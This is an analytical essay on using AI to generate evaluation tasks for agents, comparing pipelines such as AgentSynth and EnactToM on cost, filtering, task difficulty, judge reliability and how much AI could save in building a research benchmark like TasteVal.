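*AgentSynth* generates tasks in ordinary desktop software. A language model receives a description of an imaginary user and proposes a small task for that person. An agent carries it out, and a second model checks the result. If the agent finished only part of the task, another model rewrites the task description to match what the agent did. The pipeline repeats this process with follow-up tasks until it has a sequence of six. In one sequence, a college student finds the date of a graduation ceremony, adds it to a calendar and sets a reminder.

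A sequence of six small tasks takes about 50 steps and costs about $0.60. The pipeline makes six tasks from it by using the first small task alone, then merging the first two, and so on up to all six, so each one costs about $0.10. But these tasks overlap heavily, since the longest contains all the others. For measuring a model's ability, they are closer to one family of tasks than to six independent ones, so $0.60 is a fairer estimate of the cost of an independent task.

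*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) generates puzzles in a simulated house, where several agents must work together although each has different information and can send only a few messages. An AI coding agent writes the puzzle's formal goal first, then the instructions and each agent's private information. The pipeline checks that the objects in the goal exist, and two language models score the puzzle on eight criteria. The pipeline then does a trial run in which every agent sees all the private information. If the agents still fail, it rejects the puzzle because it may be impossible.

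| What the price covers | Cost |
|---|---|
| *AgentSynth*: one of six overlapping tasks | $0.10 |
| *AgentSynth*: one sequence | $0.60 |
| *EnactToM*: one attempt to generate a task | $0.52 |
| *EnactToM*: one task that passes generation | $0.74 |
| *EnactToM*: one task kept in the final suite | $9.70 |
| TasteVal: design labor for one finished task | $3,570 |

A builder who budgets $0.74 for each *EnactToM* task will run out of money after about 8% of the suite, because $0.74 covers only one attempt that passes generation, while each task kept costs $9.70. Juneja and colleagues report about 13 attempts for each task kept. That count seems to include only attempts that passed generation, since 13 times $0.74 is $9.62. If failed attempts count too, $9.70 would pay for almost 19.

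The filtering is worthwhile. Without the trial run, 51% of the generated tasks were impossible even for agents with all the information. Without the two judges, 50% to 90% of tasks failed later quality checks.

Filtering this heavily works because each attempt costs about 50 cents. If a builder generated TasteVal-sized tasks, kept one in 13 and gave every candidate one trial run at $282, the trial runs alone would cost $3,666 per finished task, slightly more than Jaffe and Sherburn's design labor. Cheaper checks could remove many candidates before the trial run, but the builder would then rely on those checks to identify good research problems from their descriptions.

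### Variations on familiar problems

A model that has learned from existing tasks may just produce similar ones. Jaffe and Sherburn provide some indirect evidence for this. They had a model classify 540 final TasteVal entries by 18 other models, and none included a component that was new to the literature. Neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs.

The human experts didn't invent anything new either, by the same classification. These results are also about solutions, while a task generator has to invent problems. Combining familiar parts in a new way can be enough to invent a problem, as in the nine-language task.

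Lack of variety may be a bigger problem. The agent that wrote the puzzles for Juneja and colleagues could choose freely from six kinds of obstacle. All 300 puzzles used locked-off rooms and message limits, but only five used linked objects that change together. Like METR's families of similar tasks, such a suite gives less information than its size suggests.

In *AutoSciBench*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) use AI to generate data analysis tasks for biology, materials science and medical imaging. To avoid repetition, they give the generator research methods from the scientific literature as well as existing test questions, and show it a list of its earlier ideas. This should help, though the generator still starts from 100 existing questions in each field.

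Generators also have trouble writing tasks that are harder than they can solve. When *AgentSynth* had a model write each long task in one go, its agent completed 64% of the easy tasks but only 11% of the hard ones. The hard tasks it completed weren't much harder for the model under test, which solved 48% of them, compared with 60% of the easy ones. Building tasks from small steps worked much better. The pipeline still completed 52% of its longest tasks, while the tested model's success rate fell from 62% on the shortest to 14% on the longest.

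This method works because the generator already knows each step when it writes the final task. It can't work the same way for an unsolved research problem, because nobody knows the steps. But a task with a continuous score needs only a starting solution, which a model can easily write, and good reason to think that much better results are possible. Someone still has to judge whether the problem is worth solving. When models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful.

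### Filtering by what models fail

Many pipelines keep or revise tasks according to how well current models do on them. This keeps a suite from saturating immediately, but it can make the results harder to interpret.

Juneja and colleagues made a standard and a hard version of their suite. For both, they gave the generator examples of earlier tasks. Current models had failed 80% of the examples used for the standard version and 90% of those used for the hard one.

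| Model | Success rate, standard | Success rate, hard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 3.3% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8% | 3.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5% | 8.3% |

The model that places last on the standard version places first on the hard one. This reversal probably isn't real, because the standard errors on the hard version are around two percentage points, so most of the differences there could be chance. For the last three models, some runs were missing and counted as failures, which may have lowered their scores. The generator succeeded in making difficult tasks, but scores on them give little information about which model is better, whereas scores on the standard version clearly separate the best models from the worst.

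AI models in general struggle to write tasks of the right difficulty. *AutoDataBench* (2026) had five leading models write tasks for a target model, aiming for it to solve each task between 12.5% and 75% of the time. The five models could identify the target's weaknesses from records of its behavior. They mainly struggled to write tasks that it would solve sometimes, rather than always or never.

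Keeping only the tasks that a model fails raises the share of faulty tasks in a suite. Suppose 10% of a builder's candidate tasks are impossible, and a model solves 80% of the sound ones. Out of 100 candidates, the model fails 10 impossible tasks and 18 sound ones. If the builder keeps only those 28 tasks, about 36% of the suite is impossible. Juneja and colleagues can catch impossible puzzles with the trial run with full information, since agents fail these puzzles even when nothing is hidden from them. A research task has no hidden information to reveal, so its builder needs a reference solution or a capable person to show that it can be solved.

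People who build tasks by hand, as in TasteVal and OWE-Bench, also reject tasks that are too easy for models, but they don't report discarding 12 for every one they keep. Continuous scores also reduce the need for this filtering, because a task that every model can do reasonably well can still show which one does best.

### Comparing generated and human-made tasks

*A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a paper on testing agents that use software tools, proposes three standards for a suite of tasks. The tasks should be valid, meaning that a program can check success and the check is correct. They should cover structurally different kinds of work, and they should be difficult enough to separate strong models from weak ones without being impossible for all of them.

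Kim and colleagues compared generated tasks with human-made ones. Agents' average accuracy on the generated tasks was 22.4 percentage points lower in computational biology and 25.5 points lower in materials science. AI judges also rated the generated tasks higher for quality in all three fields. The difference in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the pipeline revises each task until agents struggle with it. Wrong answer keys would also lower accuracy, so the result depends on how well the pipeline checks its answers.

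Measured task quality also depends on the judges. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a person and three AI judges rated the same 50 generated tasks for conversational agents. The correlations between the human and AI ratings ranged from 0.32 to 0.67. Ignoring ties, this means that an AI judge and the person agreed on which of two tasks was better in 66% to 84% of cases. AI ratings are therefore good enough to find some of the weaker tasks in a large pool, but a small difference in average ratings doesn't show that generated tasks are better than human-made ones.

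When people checked the tasks themselves, the results were mixed. They found 91% of a sample of 100 *AgentSynth* tasks feasible and realistic, but a 9% error rate can damage a measurement more than having far fewer tasks. Juneja and colleagues did better on a narrower question. In 49 of 50 puzzles, the agents had to reason about each other's knowledge as deeply as the formal goal required.

Generated tasks can also change which model comes first. On the 30 tasks from Li and colleagues' pipeline, GPT-6 Astra beats GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.93 to 0.84. On the other 47, Sol is slightly ahead, 0.57 to 0.54. This may be due to the type of task rather than how the tasks were built, because the generated tasks all require agents to copy a program, while many of the others require them to repair one. By contrast, *AgentSynth* found that its two tested models ranked in the same order with four different generators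 at all six levels of difficulty. But one of those models was much stronger than the other, so their order was unlikely to change.

None of these comparisons involves original machine learning research. An evaluator could make one that does by taking eight generated tasks that passed TasteVal's criteria, having experts attempt them under TasteVal's conditions, and checking whether the models rank in the same order. With three experts per task, the human attempts would cost about $219,000, regardless of what the tasks cost to generate.

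### How much AI could save

Evaluators who want to compare models with people need human attempts at generated tasks, just as they do for other tasks. These attempts are affordable when the tasks are short. *AgentSynth* had people try 20 of its hardest desktop tasks, and they completed 70%, while GPT-5.1 with an advanced scaffold completed 14%. On TasteVal, three expert attempts cost over $27,000 per task.

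A model might one day predict how well an expert would do. Jaffe and Sherburn tested a simpler kind of prediction with 1,173 experiments from four of their tasks. Models had to predict each experiment's score from its description and the results of earlier experiments in the same run. The best models' error was about halfway between the error from repeating the last score and the smallest error that random noise allows. But predicting an expert's final result before the run starts is much harder, and an evaluator couldn't use that prediction as evidence that a model has beaten people.

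The largest possible saving on TasteVal follows from its cost split. Design labor comes to about $28,600 and the expert runs to $219,000. If AI did all the design work for free and the experts still made their attempts, the builders would save:

28,600 / (28,600 + 219,000) ≈ 11.5%

If AI removed all of the design hours, the total would fall from about $248,000 to $219,000. Removing only half of them would save under 6%. If the budget also included the main experiment's model runs, which cost roughly $267,000, removing all of the design hours would save only 5.5%.

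The builders could have made nine tasks instead of eight for the original $248,000. The ninth task would have narrowed the confidence interval by about 6%, based on the formula for the variance of a mean score.

The saving depends heavily on how many experts attempt each task:

| Experts per task | Cost of expert runs per task | Saving if design is free |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $27,369 | 12% |
| 2 | $18,246 | 16% |
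| 1 | $9,123 | 28% |
| None | $0 | 100% |

AI could save a much larger share on tasks that are slow to build but quick to do. Gill and colleagues spent 9 to 18 hours building each of their office tasks, while a human attempt would have taken about three. If all those hours cost the same, building the task would account for 75% to 86% of the combined cost.

Saving time may be a better reason than saving money to use AI to build a suite like TasteVal. People who know both machine learning research and how to build evaluations spent about 240 hours designing its eight tasks. If AI did most of that work, the same people could supervise several times as many tasks. But they would have to find and pay about three more qualified experts for each task they added.
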